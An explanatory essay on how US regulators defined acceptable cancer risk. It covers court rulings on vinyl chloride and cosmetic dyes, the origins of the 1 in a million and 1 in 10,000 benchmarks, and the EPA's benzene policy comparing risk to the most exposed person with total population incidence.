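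The section's legislative history also weighed against a zero-emissions requirement. The Senate's bill included a ban that would have covered carcinogens, since nobody could show that they were harmless. Bork took the removal of that ban as strong evidence that Congress had rejected a mandatory zero-emissions standard. He read Muskie's warning that a standard might allow no measurable emissions to mean only that such a standard was possible.

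Bork's last argument relied on the EPA's 1979 list. He thought it "simply not possible" that Congress had meant to shut down so much of the economy without a single member mentioning it. This is less convincing than the argument from the abandoned bill. The senators had expected section 112 to cover only a few pollutants, and they may have said nothing about steel and electricity because they did not foresee that the section would affect those industries. If so, their silence is little evidence of what they wanted for the pollutants they had in mind.

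The EPA lost because it had never decided whether the risk remaining under its 1976 rule was acceptable. It had estimated the number of cancers before and after the rule, but had not said whether the remaining number was significant or how it related to an ample margin of safety. At the hearing, a judge asked about a pollutant known to do harm at 100 parts per million. The agency's lawyer replied that the EPA could set the limit at 99 if equipment could do no better and going lower would cost far too much. Since 99 parts per million would almost certainly also do harm, the court concluded that the EPA had based its decision on technology instead of health.

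The court ordered the EPA to decide first, without considering cost or technology, what level was "safe", meaning that it carried an acceptable risk. The EPA could consider cost and technology only afterward, when deciding how much lower to set the limit to provide an ample margin of safety. If the Administrator found that no level above zero carried an acceptable risk, the limit had to be zero.

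Bork was also sceptical of the linear model. He wrote that a straight line will always show some risk because of "the rules of arithmetic", not because anyone knows that the risk is there. That is true of any rising line drawn from zero. He also said there was no particular reason to think the true relationship was a straight line, which goes too far, because if a pollutant adds to a process that already causes cancer, the relationship should be nearly straight at low doses. His ruling did not depend on this point, because it allowed the EPA to accept even a real risk.

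After the ruling, EPA could still use best available technology to set the margin of safety, but no longer to define what was safe. *Vinyl Chloride*, EPA's summary of the rule, was updated in December 2025 and still gives the aim as reducing emissions to "the level attainable with best available control technology".

### Two dyes

Three months after the vinyl chloride ruling, the same appeals court reached the opposite result about a much smaller risk. *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) concerned two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved for cosmetics applied to the skin. Both caused cancer in laboratory animals. The FDA estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red.

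Congress passed a separate Delaney Clause for colour additives in 1960. Like the clause for food additives, it forbids the FDA to approve a substance found to cause cancer in people or animals. The FDA argued that the clause had an unstated exception for trivial risks, because courts often assume that Congress does not want agencies to spend effort on trivial matters.

Judge Stephen Williams, who had also sat on the vinyl chloride case, agreed that the risks were trivial if the estimates were right. If all 240 million Americans had used the orange dye at the highest exposure, the FDA's figure would imply about one cancer every 5,500 years. But he concluded that the law allowed no exception, because its wording was rigid and Congress had considered giving the agency more discretion over carcinogenic dyes and had declined. He suggested that Congress might also have thought dyes were of little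 value, so that a mistaken ban would do the public little harm.

The highest estimate of the average risk left by the 1976 vinyl chloride rule was nearly 300,000 times the risk from the orange dye. The court allowed the EPA to decide that such a risk was acceptable, but forbade the FDA to accept the far smaller one. These rulings are consistent readings of two different statutes, though the result looks absurd as policy. Congress had removed a ban from the Clean Air Act before passing it, but had put one into the law on dyes and kept it there. The dye law also shows that Congress knew how to require zero when it wanted to, further evidence against the NRDC's reading of section 112.

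### Who decides what is acceptable?

Requiring an "acceptable" risk leaves the regulator to decide what level is acceptable. Under a linear no-threshold model, halving emissions halves the risk at every level, so there is no natural cutoff. If an Administrator accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000, no experiment can show that a critic who prefers 1 in 100,000 is wrong.

It is hard to say whether a risk is acceptable without asking what people gain by taking it or what it would cost to avoid, as Bork's opinions illustrate. In 1986 he thought that a regulator who considered only health would always choose zero emissions. In 1987 he required the EPA to decide what risk was acceptable by considering only health, and expected that it could do so without requiring zero emissions. He explained this with Stevens's example of driving a car. But people accept the danger of driving because they want to get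 somewhere, and someone who lives beside a PVC factory may get nothing in return for breathing its emissions.

The rule still places some limits on an agency. The agency can compare the risk from a factory with other risks that the public tolerates before it considers what the factory's owners can afford. If the factory's risk is much larger, the agency cannot call it safe merely because control is expensive. This would prevent the outcome that the EPA's lawyer had defended, a limit of 99 parts per million for a pollutant that does harm at 100.

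Another complaint is that agencies disguise the choice as science. In *Shifting Sands*, Coglianese and Marchant (2004) argue that when a pollutant has no threshold, any limit above zero must come from some principle other than the evidence of harm. Their main example is the EPA's 1997 standards for ozone and fine particles. The agency defended the standards as scientific, although its own analysis predicted a substantial number of early deaths each year from particles at levels below the limit. They say that appealing to science let the EPA avoid explaining why it protected people from some of these effects and not from others. The two had filed a brief in the litigation over these standards, and Marchant had earlier represented the truckers who challenged them.

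The law professor Lisa Heinzerling defended the EPA, arguing that the agency had never established that these pollutants do harm all the way down to zero, and that it need not treat every effect on the body as "adverse". Coglianese and Marchant reply that deciding which effects count as adverse is a policy choice. They seem to be right, because evidence can show that a gas slightly reduces some people's breathing capacity for an afternoon, but not whether the government should prevent it.

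An agency can legitimately make a policy choice if Congress has asked it to. Section 112 required the Administrator to set the level that "in his judgment" was safe enough, and the 1987 court said his job included deciding "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live." The justices in the benzene case, who agreed on little else, also agreed on this. Thurgood Marshall wrote in dissent that facts alone cannot settle whether a risk is tolerable, and Stevens replied that OSHA's finding that a risk was significant would indeed depend largely on policy.

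Rehnquist's objection, that Congress must make such choices itself, has not prevailed. An appeals court revived a version of it in 1999, holding that the EPA needed a clearer principle for its ozone and particle standards. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2001 and upheld the Clean Air Act's delegation. In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, but it said judges must still respect discretion Congress has validly given an agency.

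So the critics are right that no scientist could have found the acceptable level of vinyl chloride, but, as the defenders point out, the law gave that task to the EPA Administrator. It provided no way to tell whether he had done it well. The 1987 court declined to say how he should decide what was safe or what evidence he would need. It left the EPA to propose an answer, and two years later the agency proposed a numerical one.

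## Where did the acceptable-risk numbers come from?

American regulators took their first numerical definition of a safe dose of a carcinogen from Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan's 1961 paper on tests in mice, *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*. It argued that no experiment could prove a dose harmless, so scientists had to name a risk they would tolerate before they could calculate a safe dose. Mantel and Bryan suggested 1 in 100 million, which they called "virtual safety". At that risk, lifelong exposure of every American alive in 1961 would have caused about two cancers in 70 years. Mantel and Bryan called the figure arbitrary and said that other definitions might suit other conditions.

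Mantel and Bryan thought that insisting on absolute safety could leave people less safe. Nobody could demonstrate absolute safety, so regulators tended to accept a test in which no animal developed a tumour. But if none of 100 mice develops a tumour, a scientist can be 99 percent confident only that the risk is below 4.5 percent. Their method treated the risk as 4.5 percent, then reduced the dose until the risk fell to 1 in 100 million. With the shallow dose-response slope they assumed, that meant dividing the dose by about 8,300. If none of 1,000 mice had a tumour, the divisor fell to about 1,000, so a company could get a higher limit by running a larger test. Toxicologists' customary factor of 100 did not depend on the size of the test.

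### How much is "no residue"?

The FDA needed an acceptable-risk figure because of an exception to the Delaney Clause. The exception let farmers give livestock a carcinogenic drug if an approved test found no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. One such drug was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that makes cattle gain weight faster. An insensitive test could miss residues, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive the test must be. In the Federal Register (1973), it proposed using a version of Mantel and Bryan's method, with their risk of 1 in 100 million as an example. It called the resulting level "arbitrary but conservative".

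The final rule, in 1977, raised the permitted risk to 1 in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* reproduces the FDA's later explanation from its notices. Many commenters had said that 1 in 100 million was unnecessarily strict, and the FDA agreed that it restricted useful products without much benefit to health. Outside suggestions ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The agency wanted a risk that would not significantly increase human cancer but was otherwise "as high as possible", so that farmers and food companies could use the products Congress had meant to allow. It had difficulty choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and took the stricter figure. Rodricks (2019), an FDA scientist at the time, credits the change to Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's chief lawyer until 1975.

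The hundredfold increase in acceptable risk, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million, raises the permitted dose only about sevenfold on Mantel and Bryan's slope. The choice of curve can matter more than the choice of risk. For the chloroform data, Mantel and Bryan's slope gives a dose of about 0.0007 milligrams per kilogram per day at a risk of 1 in 100 million. A straight line gives 0.00015 at a risk of 1 in a million, which is nearly five times stricter even though the accepted risk is higher.

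In the preamble to a later version of the rule, the FDA called its method an "operational definition" of "no residue", because the agency could never conclude that no trace of a drug remained. The Justice Department eventually found that the statute did not support this definition. The FDA has since amended its rules on carcinogenic animal drugs, but they were still in force in August 2026.

### One in a thousand at work

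The usual benchmark for workplace carcinogens, a risk of 1 in 1,000, comes from Justice Stevens's example of petrol vapour in the 1980 benzene ruling. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, adopted it as a guide and generally compares it with the estimated risk to someone exposed at the legal limit for a 45-year working life.

OSHA uses the 1 in 1,000 figure to show that it may tighten a limit. How far it tightens the limit depends on what employers can feasibly do, so the remaining risk may still be above 1 in 1,000. The benchmark is therefore not the risk that OSHA considers safe for workers. More broadly, the ruling made it necessary to quantify risk. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* describes it as a major push for risk assessment within agencies.

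### Four proposals for benzene

After the 1987 vinyl chloride ruling, the EPA had to decide what risk was acceptable before it considered cost. It withdrew or reopened several decisions on benzene, and in July 1988 the EPA asked the public to comment on four approaches:

- **Approach A** weighed all the health evidence case by case, with a preference for a maximum individual risk of 1 in 10,000 or less.
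- **Approach B** accepted up to one cancer a year from each category of source, such as benzene storage tanks.
- **Approach C** accepted a maximum individual risk of up to 1 in 10,000.
- **Approach D** accepted a maximum individual risk of up to 1 in a million.

Maximum individual risk is the estimated lifetime cancer risk of a person exposed to the highest modelled concentration for 70 years. Under every approach, the EPA would consider cost and feasibility afterward. It expected some plants to close under Approaches C and D because no known equipment could reduce the plants' emissions enough.

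To help with the choice, the EPA compiled a survey of risks that Americans already faced or that regulators had allowed. Its notice included these examples:

| Source of risk | Lifetime risk to an individual | Cases or deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Radon in homes (high estimates) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| Driving | about 1 in 100 | about 50,000 |
| Natural background radiation at sea level | about 3 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
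| Tripping and falling | about 1 in 10,000 | 470 |
| PCBs in fish, at the FDA's limit | 7 in 100,000 | 34 |
| Permitted uses of chlorobenzilate, a pesticide | 1 to 7 in a million | 2 to 9 |
| Rabies | about 1 in 10 million | 1.5 |

The EPA concluded that no single level of risk was acceptable in every case. Estimates of accident risk came from records of deaths, while estimates of pollution risk came from models and cautious assumptions. Acceptability also depended on whether people had chosen the risk, whether they were compensated for it, and the benefits of the activity.

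Most commenters preferred Approach A or Approach D. In September 1989 the EPA announced a combination of all four approaches. First, it would presume that a maximum individual risk of about 1 in 10,000 or lower was acceptable, but would also consider the expected number of cancers, the strength of the evidence and other health information. These factors could lead it to reject a risk below that level or accept one above it. In the second step, it would try to limit the risk to about 1 in a million for as many people as possible, taking account of cost and feasibility.

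The EPA gave two main reasons for choosing 1 in 10,000. The figure was within the range of risks in its survey and lower than many common ones, and it was consistent with many of the agency's earlier decisions. The first reason is weak because the survey ran from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. That range also included Approach D's 1 in a million, and a risk of 1 in 100, which the EPA was very unlikely to accept from a factory. The survey allowed 1 in 10,000 to be compared with other risks, but it gave no reason to choose that figure over one ten times higher or lower.

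Congress wrote these benchmarks into the Clean Air Act in 1990. Under the amended section 112, a risk of 1 in a million to the most exposed person is the trigger for considering tighter limits on carcinogens. The section also preserves the EPA's 1989 interpretation of "ample margin of safety", which includes the figure of 1 in 10,000.

### What agencies had done before

The EPA's appeal to earlier decisions is easier to check. In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions on carcinogens, mostly from 1976 to 1985, and compared the risk estimated before each decision with what the agency did. They took the agencies' estimates at face value because they wanted to know how officials had responded to them. Most of these estimates were upper bounds. The FDA's estimate of 1,200 deaths a year from saccharin, for example, meant between zero and 1,200.

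The agencies had responded quite consistently to very high and very low risks, although the levels depended on how many people were exposed:

| | Few people exposed | Whole US population exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

For risks between these levels, agencies acted only when saving a life cost less than about $2 million. Above the upper level, they acted whatever the cost. Travis and colleagues had cost figures for only 23 chemicals and acknowledged that the data for this part of the pattern were limited. They also had few decisions about small groups at high risk, so they included 19 workplace decisions, assuming that agencies should protect the public at least as strictly as workers.

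This supports the EPA's claim that 1 in 10,000 matched its past practice, but the practice was recent, perhaps only about five years old when the EPA was citing it in 1989. Travis and colleagues report that before 1980 agencies had generally agreed to ignore only risks below 1 in a million, however many people were exposed. Every decision that left a risk below the newer, looser boundary came after 1983. Nearly all the decisions behind the table came from the Reagan administration, which was generally reluctant to add regulations.

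Other reviewers found less order in the agencies' decisions. GAO (1987), the investigative office of Congress, examined three cases at the FDA and OSHA and judged the scientific risk assessments generally adequate, but could not clearly tell why the agencies had decided as they did. March Sadowitz and John Graham (1995) found that agencies still disagreed, with one another and internally, about which cancer risks were insignificant. These findings are compatible with those of Travis and colleagues, because the upper and lower levels in the table differ 40-fold for small groups and 300-fold for the whole population, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Travis and colleagues also drew their boundaries after plotting the decisions, which partly explains the good fit.

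### Are the numbers arbitrary?

The toxicologist Kathryn Kelly asked agencies where the figure of 1 in a million had come from. She reported that one person called it a "purely political decision" that agencies had made behind closed doors in the 1970s, and that someone at a federal agency told her she shouldn't be asking such questions. In *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Kelly (1991) concluded that the figure had no scientific or regulatory basis and that its use appeared arbitrary.

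She was right that nobody had derived the figure from science. But the officials' account of secrecy doesn't fit the FDA's own record. The agency proposed one number in public, received comments, chose another and published its reasons. Those reasons were enough to rule out a risk of 1 in 100, which would have meant many cancers among people who ate meat, and 1 in 100 million, which would have kept useful drugs off the market for very little gain in health. They still left a wide range in between, and the FDA admitted that it could hardly choose between two figures a hundredfold apart.

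The older methods were arbitrary too. In 1979 the FDA pointed out that a safety factor produces a "safe" dose without anyone considering how much risk remains, and said that with carcinogens it had "squarely to face the level of risk". When an agency states a number, critics can argue that it is too high or too low, and the agency has a harder time being strict with one company and lenient with another.

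The charge of arbitrariness is strongest when agencies reuse a number outside its original setting. The FDA chose 1 in a million for traces of drugs in food that most Americans ate, and assumed a particular dose-response curve. Kelly found the same figure in common use at hazardous waste sites, which may have only a few hundred people living nearby. A reason for accepting the figure in one case may not apply in the other, and the same figure can correspond to very different doses, as the chloroform example shows.

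### Risks that people choose

Accepting the danger of driving does not mean accepting an equal danger from a nearby factory, which people did not choose and may not benefit from. The FDA made a similar comparison in 1977, when it defended a risk level of 1 in a million partly by noting that about 1 in 4,000 Americans died in motor accidents each year.

One reply is that the agencies set their limits far below the risks people choose. The EPA's presumptive limit of 1 in 10,000 was about a hundredth of its estimate for driving, and it applied to the most exposed neighbour, while the driving figure was an average. A large enough margin might make up for the neighbours' lack of choice. But the EPA never explained how large the margin should be, or said that it had chosen its limit this way.

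The survey also covered risks that nobody chooses, such as natural radiation and limits on PCBs in fish, but these examples do little to answer the objection. People put up with natural radiation because they can't avoid most of it, which doesn't justify a company adding to it. The PCB limit shows what the FDA was willing to allow, not whether the people eating the fish would have agreed. The objection therefore seems right about the survey. But it doesn't show that 1 in 10,000 is too high, because a regulator could defend that figure on other grounds, such as the cost of reducing the risk further.

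### Leaving out the benefits

In its 1988 notice, the EPA itself objected to judging a risk without considering what people gain from it. It complained that the court had forced it to ignore factors that "EPA (or anyone)" would normally consider in calling a risk acceptable. Benzene went into nylon, tyres and refrigerators, and a limit that closed plants would affect far more people than the plants' owners.

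The agency considers costs and benefits at the second step, when it sets the actual limit. This is the usual reply, but it is only a partial answer because the second step can only make the limit stricter. If the EPA finds a risk of 1 in 1,000 unacceptable on health grounds, the factory must reduce it, regardless of how useful its products are or how much the reduction costs.

There is a good argument for such a ceiling. Without one, a small benefit to millions of customers could outweigh a serious risk to a few families beside the plant. Even before the court required a ceiling, agencies had behaved much as if they had one. In the decisions Travis and colleagues reviewed, cost affected whether agencies acted on moderate risks but did not stop them from acting on the highest ones.

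Officials may not be able to choose the ceiling itself without thinking about cost. The EPA's 1988 notice set out the four approaches alongside estimates of the plant closures and job losses they would cause. The agency could lawfully use those estimates only in the second step, but the officials who chose the acceptable risk had already seen them.

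## Whose risk counts, the most exposed person's or the population's?

The risk limit of about 1 in 10,000 that the EPA adopted in 1989 applies to the neighbour who breathes the most polluted air. It does not restrict how many people get cancer. A factory in a desert and a factory in a city can both meet it, although the one in the city will probably cause far more cancers. The EPA therefore also estimated how many cancers each kind of benzene source would cause. This estimate and the risk to the most exposed person often supported different decisions.

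### Two calculations

To estimate the maximum individual risk, the EPA used a computer model of wind and weather to calculate concentrations around each plant, and took the highest one at any place where census data showed people living. It then multiplied this by the unit risk, the added lifetime risk per unit of concentration:

maximum individual risk = unit risk × highest concentration

The EPA's unit risk for benzene was 0.026 per part per million. The highest concentration it modelled near factories making ethylbenzene and styrene, which go into plastics, was 0.8 parts per billion, or 0.0008 parts per million. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 2 in 100,000. Coke by-product plants, which recover benzene and tar from the gas given off when coal is baked into coke, were much dirtier. The model gave 230 parts per billion near one of them, a risk of 6 in 1,000.

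Incidence is the number of cancer cases a year that an exposure is expected to cause in the whole exposed population. To calculate it, the EPA divides the population into groups with similar risks. If n₁ people have a lifetime risk of r₁, n₂ people have a risk of r₂, and so on, then

incidence = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …) / 70

The sum in brackets is the number of cases expected over a lifetime, and dividing by 70 converts it into cases per year.

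Suppose that 100 people live beside a plant and each has a 1 in 1,000 risk of getting cancer from it over 70 years. They can expect 0.1 cases in that time, or one every 700 years. Now suppose that 70 million people each have a 1 in a million risk from another source over the same period. They can expect 70 cases, or one a year. The second source causes 700 times as many cancers, although each person's risk is a thousand times smaller.

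Suppose one exposure gives a few people a cancer risk above 1 in 10,000, and another gives many people a lower risk but is expected to cause more cases in total. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on individual risk would prohibit only the first exposure, while a limit of, say, half a case a year across the population could prohibit only the second.

### Spreading the same dose over more people

In the linear no-threshold model, each person's risk is the unit risk u multiplied by the concentration c that the person breathes. The formula for incidence then becomes

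incidence = (u / 70) × (n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the total person-dose, found by multiplying each concentration by the number of people who breathe it and adding the results. For a given total, incidence is the same however the exposure is distributed. In the EPA's example, two people each exposed to 1 part per million count the same as one person exposed to 2 parts per million.

A company can therefore lower the maximum individual risk without preventing any cancers. Suppose that a chemical has a unit risk of 1 in 100,000 per microgram per cubic metre, and that a factory with a short chimney exposes 1,000 people to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. Each person's lifetime risk is 1 in 10,000, and the incidence is 0.0014 cases a year. The company then builds a taller chimney, which spreads the same total exposure over 100,000 people, at 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre each. The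 maximum individual risk falls to 1 in a million, but the incidence is still 0.0014 cases a year.

In practice a taller chimney can change the person-dose too, which falls if the wind carries the gas out to sea and rises if the wind blows it over a city. Some chemicals also break down before they reach anybody, though the EPA judged benzene too stable for this to matter much.

The result also depends on the assumption that risk is proportional to concentration. If risk were proportional to the square of the concentration, the taller chimney would cut the incidence a hundredfold, because a hundred times as many people would each have a ten-thousandth of the risk. If nobody were harmed below 1 microgram, the taller chimney would prevent every case. Dilution is therefore a real remedy for a pollutant with a threshold, but much less attractive under the linear model.

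Moving a factory can have the opposite effect. If the company rebuilds it in an empty district with a single house, as far away as the nearest house was at the old site, the maximum individual risk stays the same and the incidence drops to almost zero. Only a cut in emissions is sure to reduce both figures, and under the linear model it reduces them in the same proportion.

### The benzene results of 1989

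The EPA applied its new policy to five kinds of benzene source. One of them, plants making maleic anhydride, had already switched to a cheaper raw material and no longer emitted any benzene. The results for the others were:

| Source | Maximum individual risk before | Maximum individual risk after | Cases a year before | Cases a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylbenzene and styrene process vents | 2 in 100,000 | unchanged | 0.003 | unchanged |
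| Benzene storage vessels | 4 in 100,000 to 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Coke by-product plants | 7 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 2 | 0.05 |
| Equipment leaks | 6 in 10,000 | unchanged | 0.2 | unchanged |

Almost all of the improvement came from the coke by-product plants. Many of their tanks had open vents or missing covers. The rule required the plants to enclose the tanks and pipe the vapour back into the process, which was expected to remove about 97 percent of the benzene. Individual risk fell 35-fold and incidence about 40-fold, much as the linear model implies when a plant captures a pollutant instead of spreading it.

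The EPA put the cost of the new standards at about $16 million a year, or roughly $8 million for each cancer prevented. It rejected a further step for the coke plants. That step would have cost another $6 million a year and lowered the incidence from 0.05 to 0.03 cancers a year, or $300 million for each cancer prevented, without changing the maximum individual risk.

Two of the four sources still had an estimated risk above 1 in 10,000. For the coke plants, the EPA argued that the estimate of 2 in 10,000 was probably too high because it assumed that every plant would run at full capacity for 70 years, even though the industry was declining. For equipment leaks, recent inspections suggested that actual emissions were lower than the estimates by a factor of 5 to 20 or more, which would put the risk between 3 in 100,000 and 1.2 in 10,000. The agency had good reasons for both adjustments, but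 it described them in words without calculating new figures, so a company could reasonably conclude that 1 in 10,000 was open to argument.

The benefits and the remaining risks were very unevenly distributed. For the coke by-product plants, the EPA estimated the following after the new controls:

| Individual lifetime risk | People | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.0002 |
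| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 0.01 |
| Below 1 in a million | 70 million | 0.04 |

The 100 people with the highest risks can expect one cancer among them every 5,000 years. The 70 million people in the bottom row have an average risk of about 1 in 25 million, but they account for about 80 percent of the expected cancers.

The EPA also reported that over 99 percent of the people living within 50 kilometres of the benzene sources would have a risk of no more than about 1 in a million. This percentage depends on how far from the plant the agency counts, and including more distant people raises it without making anybody safer. Around the ethylbenzene and styrene plants, the figure was at least 90 percent within 20 kilometres, and the EPA expected it to reach 99 percent if it extended the model to 50 kilometres. For equipment leaks, the fraction of a percent with a higher risk came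 to about a million people.

### Why the EPA used both measures

Approach B, the EPA's 1988 proposal to accept up to one cancer a year from each category of source, had some technical advantages. The estimate of maximum individual risk depends heavily on the concentration at one spot, so an error about the wind or the position of the factory fence can change it greatly. Such errors partly cancel out when the agency adds up exposure across the area. Incidence also measures total harm, which is arguably what a law protecting "public health" is about.

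But the approach would have let a small number of people face very high risks. Four of the source categories the EPA examined caused less than one cancer case a year but exposed someone to a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Whether an industry met the limit also depended on how officials defined a category. An industry's leaking pipes may together cause many cancers even if each pipe causes almost none, so an agency could bring the industry under the limit by dividing it into smaller categories.

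A limit on individual risk alone has the opposite defect, because it ignores how many people are exposed. The EPA suggested that a risk of 1 in 100 might be acceptable if one person faced it but not if 1,000 people did. At the other extreme, about 200 million Americans lived within 50 kilometres of a coal-fired boiler, and each had a risk below 1 in a million from the radioactive elements in its emissions. The agency's strictest proposed limit on individual risk would have allowed these exposures, yet the agency estimated that the boilers caused more than one cancer a year.

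People who wrote to the EPA disagreed about what the law required. According to the EPA's summary, some said Congress was concerned with the general population, "not small risks to a few individuals". Others replied that public health consists of the health of individuals, including the most susceptible, wherever they live. The agency answered that neither Congress nor the court had ruled out any measure of risk, so it could consider them all.

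The agency ultimately set a presumptive limit on maximum individual risk but no number for incidence. It explained that a preferred level of incidence would protect the population as a whole without guaranteeing any individual a particular level of protection.

This explains why the agency needed a limit on individual risk, but not why it refused to limit incidence as well. In 1988 it had published a graph combining the two limits, which shaded the exposures at which nobody's risk exceeded 1 in 10,000 and the whole population had less than one case a year. Two fixed limits would have been easier for the public to check, but less flexible. By the EPA's published estimates, the coke plants and the equipment leaks would both have exceeded the limit on individual risk. The agency wanted to consider the quality of its evidence, including whether a chemical was known to cause cancer in people or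 had only caused it in a few animal tests.

The two measures are also easy to confuse. The EPA put the average lifetime risk of dying in a car accident at about 5 in 1,000, which means roughly 150 deaths a year in a city of two million. A factory in the same city with a maximum individual risk of 5 in 1,000 would cause far less than one death a year, because almost everyone lives too far away to face a risk near the maximum.

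### Seventy years beside the factory

Maximum individual risk is the risk to a person who breathes the most polluted air near the plant 24 hours a day and never moves away. Companies and other critics objected that hardly anyone lives like this. They proposed that the EPA assume exposure for 4 to 22 hours a day over 15 to 35 years, a range based on how long plants operate and how long people stay in one home.

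Under the linear model, these proposals would reduce the estimated risk in proportion to the exposure they assume. Thirty-five years at 22 hours a day is 46 percent of the EPA's assumed exposure, which would lower the coke plants' estimated risk from 2 in 10,000 to 0.9 in 10,000, just under the presumptive limit. Fifteen years at 4 hours a day is less than 4 percent of the EPA's figure and would lower the estimate to about 7 in a million.

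The EPA replied that someone who goes indoors or leaves home does not stop breathing benzene, and that a plant might expand instead of closing. Using an average length of residence would also understate the risk to people who stay longer than average. About 100,000 Americans, or 0.04 percent of the population, spent their whole lives in one area.

The last point is weaker than it sounds. The person whose risk the EPA calculated may well not exist. If the same percentage applies to the 100 people with the highest risks near coke plants, there is only about a 4 percent chance that any of them is a lifelong resident. The EPA also declined to check that a house stood at the point of highest concentration, because its model was not accurate enough to identify that point.

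How long people stay in one house affects incidence less than it affects the most exposed person's risk. The EPA pointed out that if ten people live in a house one after another for seven years each, the expected number of cancers is the same as if one person lived there for 70 years. Moving spreads the risk among more people without reducing the total. If the plant closes after 35 years, however, both estimates are about twice as high as they should be, because they assume 70 years of emissions.

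The most exposed person also may not be the one most at risk. The unit risk for benzene came from studies of workers, who are healthier than average, and the EPA acknowledged that it might understate the risk to people with weak immune systems or chronic illnesses. A woman who is ten times as sensitive as the average person and lives where the concentration is a fifth of the maximum would face twice the "maximum" individual risk. The long hours of exposure assumed in the definition of maximum individual risk may compensate for such differences, but nobody has calculated whether they do.

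### Several plants at once

People who live in an industrial district may breathe emissions from many sources, but the EPA set its limits for one category of source at a time. Someone with a risk of 6 in 100,000 from each of two plants has a total risk of 1.2 in 10,000, even though each plant is within the limit.

In 1988 the EPA modelled each plant separately and counted people twice if they lived near two of them. With a linear model this still gives the right number of cancers, because the two doses add together, but it puts too many people at low levels of risk and too few at higher ones. The agency thought the error in the maximum risk would nearly always be small, except where two plants stood within 200 or 300 metres of each other, because concentrations fall quickly with distance.

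That answers the concern about neighbouring plants better than the concern about categories. A single styrene factory could have process vents, storage tanks and leaking valves, which the EPA assessed as three separate categories. If one house had the highest estimated exposure from all three after the 1989 rule, the total risk there would be about 6.5 in 10,000. Nearly all of that would come from the leaks, so adding the sources together changes little here, but it could change the total greatly with ten sources of similar size.

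City residents were also exposed to benzene from traffic and other sources. Average concentrations in American cities were about 1.5 to 6 parts per billion. At the EPA's unit risk, breathing that air for life carries a risk between 4 in 100,000 and 1.6 in 10,000. One commenter wanted the agency to count this background so that nobody's total risk would exceed 1 in 10,000. In some cities, the background alone would have exceeded that limit, leaving no allowance for factory emissions. The EPA decided to count only the risk from the emissions it was regulating. This is a workable way to divide responsibility among polluters, but the limit does not represent a resident's total risk from benzene, let alone from all the carcinogens in the air.

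### A few neighbours and millions of strangers

In a hypothetical case, a regulator can afford only one of two measures. The first would remove a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 for the 100 people beside the plant, preventing 0.0014 cancers a year. The second would halve a lifetime risk of 1 in a million for 70 million people, preventing 0.5 cancers a year, about 350 times as many.

The case for helping the neighbours is that each of them has far more to gain. None of the 70 million would notice a reduction of 1 in 2 million, while a risk of 1 in 1,000 is large enough to affect where a sensible person would choose to live. One argument the EPA listed for using individual risk was that it is unfair for the risk a person must accept to depend on how many others share it. Otherwise, a family beside an isolated plant would get less protection than a family beside an identical plant in a town,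 because it had fewer neighbours.

The opposing argument is that, if the estimates are right, 35 more people will get cancer over 70 years because of the small risks. Each will be as ill as a neighbour of the plant would have been, even though nobody can say in advance who they will be. It seems hard to justify letting 35 people get cancer to avoid an expected tenth of a case, and I expect most people would choose to protect the larger group if the numbers were this lopsided.

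A ceiling on individual risk can still be justified, because a regulator rarely has to choose between protecting the most exposed people and protecting the population. At the coke plants, the same equipment protected both the neighbours and the distant population. The ceiling matters most where a plant is remote and has too few neighbours to affect the population's total risk.

The taller chimney is a harder case. It prevents no cancers, but it replaces a risk of 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 people with a risk of 1 in a million for 100,000. Someone who cares about equality may consider that an improvement. The 99,000 newly exposed people have some reason to disagree, since the company has made them share a risk to meet its limit.

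### Adding up tiny risks

Some critics argue that a risk of 1 in 25 million is too small to matter to anyone, and that multiplying it by 70 million people does not make it a public health problem. The EPA partly agreed in its 1988 proposal. Under the case-by-case approach, it would have given less weight to cancers expected from very small individual risks, both because the risks were small and because the estimates were less certain.

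A risk's small size alone is a poor reason to dismiss it. A person may face a thousand sources that each carry a risk of 1 in a million, which together make a risk of 1 in 1,000. If regulators dismiss each source as trivial, they will never deal with the total.

A better reason is that the estimates for distant people are uncertain, because they depend on the dispersion model far from the plant and on the dose-response line far below the data. Errors about the wind may cancel out across many towns, but an error in the line shifts the estimates for all 70 million people in the same direction, so adding more people doesn't reduce it. If the true curve bends upward, most of the 0.04 cases a year in the bottom row of the coke plants' table may not occur.

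This doesn't mean the agency should count those cases as zero. If the line has a 10 percent chance of being right, as in the chloroform example, a tenth of the expected cases would still remain, or about 0.004 a year. Discounting the total this way accounts for the doubt about low doses, whereas a cutoff at some individual risk treats everything below it as certainly harmless. The EPA set no such cutoff in its final policy. It kept the distant cases in the total and cited their small number as one reason not to require more expensive controls.

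### Coke ovens in 2024

The EPA still uses both parts of the 1989 policy. In its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Coke Ovens* (2024), the agency reviewed the remaining risk from pushing finished coke out of the ovens, cooling it with water, and venting the ovens' exhaust through stacks. These are different sources from the by-product plants of 1989. The EPA estimated a maximum individual risk of 9 in a million from actual emissions, and 10 in a million if the plants emitted as much as allowed.

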